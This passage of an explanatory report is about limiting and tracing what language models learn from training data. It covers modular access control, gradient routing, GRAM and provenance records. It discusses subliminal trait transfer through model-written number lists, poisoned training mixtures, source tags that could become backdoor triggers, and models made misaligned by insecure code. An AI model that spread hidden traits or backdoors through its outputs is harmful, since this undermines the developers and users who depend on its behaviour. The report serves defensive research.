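Leakage from forbidden groups is zero by design, so it doesn't need to be measured. The losses in prediction quality and speed were modest. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. On text from 50 Reddit groups, it was 38% lower than the public model's for a user with access to everything, compared with 48% lower after ordinary fine-tuning on all the data. The modules added at most 1.9% to the response time when they ran in parallel. The researchers used OPT and GPT-2, and timed versions up to GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, but the guarantee doesn't depend on size.

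The guarantee depends on filing each document in the right group. Suppose a model with access to secret contracts writes number lists, and somebody files the lists as public. Changing the contracts would change the lists, and therefore the public group. $D$ and $D'$ would then no longer agree on what the employee may see, and the theorem would not apply. The modules stop influence between groups during training, but not influence that enters a group through text another model wrote.

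### Routing knowledge into removable parts

Gradient routing relaxes the separation so that one model can train on all the data. Training calculates how each example should change every weight. With gradient routing, developers block some of those changes so that examples on a chosen subject mainly alter a reserved part of the network, which can be deleted afterwards. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) applied the method to models of up to 0.7 billion parameters.

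In the largest experiment, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology to a reserved part of the model. Deleting that part damaged the whole model, so they briefly retrained it on general text, and then on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge returned. Its error on virology was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on general text. Leaving the 20 words out of the measurement made little difference, so the deletion had also removed virology knowledge that the researchers hadn't labelled. They call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part has learned something useful about viruses, it also handles unlabelled text about them, so the rest of the network learns less about them.

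In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to confine what was learned from the Spanish to a reserved part of each model. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled to measure how much leaked into the rest of the model. In one run, a model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words). After they deleted the reserved part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. At 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. By the same measure, removing only the labelled Spanish before training leaks 100% of the unlabelled Spanish.

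Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but that is a narrow range. The largest model in the study had 254 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia, and biology was the subject to be removed. It needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. With a method that removes knowledge after training, relearning took only 13 million tokens.

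*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor, GRAM, on models of up to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, which an operator can switch on or off for each user. When all the data was labelled, switching a module off had almost the same effect as never training the model on that subject. When half the data was unlabelled, an 800-million-parameter GRAM model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. A model trained with the labelled data filtered out did as well as an ordinary model after 85%. These figures don't measure leakage alone, because general knowledge of language also helps a model predict a paper on virology. Roland and colleagues made only one run at 5 billion parameters and did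 not test whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, weakens the separation.

Gradient routing does not provide noninterference, even with perfect labels. GRAM's 800-million-parameter experiment deliberately let text on a restricted subject update the shared weights half the time. In Shilov and colleagues' method, the reserved part of the model is still used in calculations on unlabelled text, so it affects how the shared weights change. An operator can reasonably use these methods to make a capability hard to recover, but not to guarantee that a document had no effect.

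They also sort data by subject or language, which doesn't help with number lists written by a teacher model that prefers owls. A developer could instead route text by its source, with one module for each model that wrote some of it. These experiments don't show whether that would work, and the developer would first have to know where the text came from.

### What a provenance record would need

A provenance record states where a piece of data came from. With such records, developers could apply Denning's rule to training. If model $M'$ results from training model $M$ on examples $d_1, \dots, d_n$, then

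$$\ell(M') = \ell(M) \sqcup \ell(d_1) \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \ell(d_n),$$

and everything $M'$ writes gets at least that label. The rule is safe but nearly useless with only the letters U and S. Language models learn from public web pages, so every model would be untrusted and a payment tool would reject everything it wrote. A list of sources would be more informative, much as Lean's separate axioms show which unverified computations a theorem depends on. The experiments suggest what the list would have to include:

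- **The exact model that wrote each example, and its ancestors.** Traits pass most easily between models that started from the same weights.
- **The instructions and data that model had at the time, with their run-time labels.** The teacher that loved pandas and the control model had identical weights, so the model's name alone would not distinguish their lists.
- **Every later change to the text.** *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the teacher's text destroyed the signal. But if a second model does the paraphrasing, it becomes a source too.
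- **The whole mixture for each training run, and the training method.** Clarke and colleagues' poisoned lists did nothing until clean lists joined them, and Nief and colleagues found that the strength of subliminal learning varied with LoRA rank.

An entry should stay on the list even if a filter finds nothing suspicious. A program can endorse a choice among four categories because the choice carries at most two bits, but 10,000 lists of ten three-digit numbers can carry about a million bits.

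The list would show which sources could have influenced a model, not which ones did. Researchers are working on ways to find out which ones did. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares the weight changes that each training example would cause with those that the model's harmful answers would cause. This method scored 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model at separating insecure code, which had made the models misaligned, from similar secure code. Guessing would score 0.5. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to find a transferred trait without knowing in advance what to look for. It assumes that the teacher shows the trait in every task, which is not true of a backdoor, and the tests used one 7-billion-parameter model.

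Provenance records could extend labels to training data, but they would mainly help with investigation. If a company discovers that a teacher was compromised, it can find every model that learned from the teacher's output, directly or through other models, and test or retrain them. To block the influence in advance, the company would need both complete records and separate modules like those of Tiwari and colleagues. But text copied from the web usually has no record, and an attacker can supply a false one.

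Developers should also keep the records out of the text that models learn from. A tag such as "written by model A" in every example from one source could become the trigger for a backdoor, like the name Michael. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such tags before mixing data from different sources, though they have not tested whether this prevents the effect.
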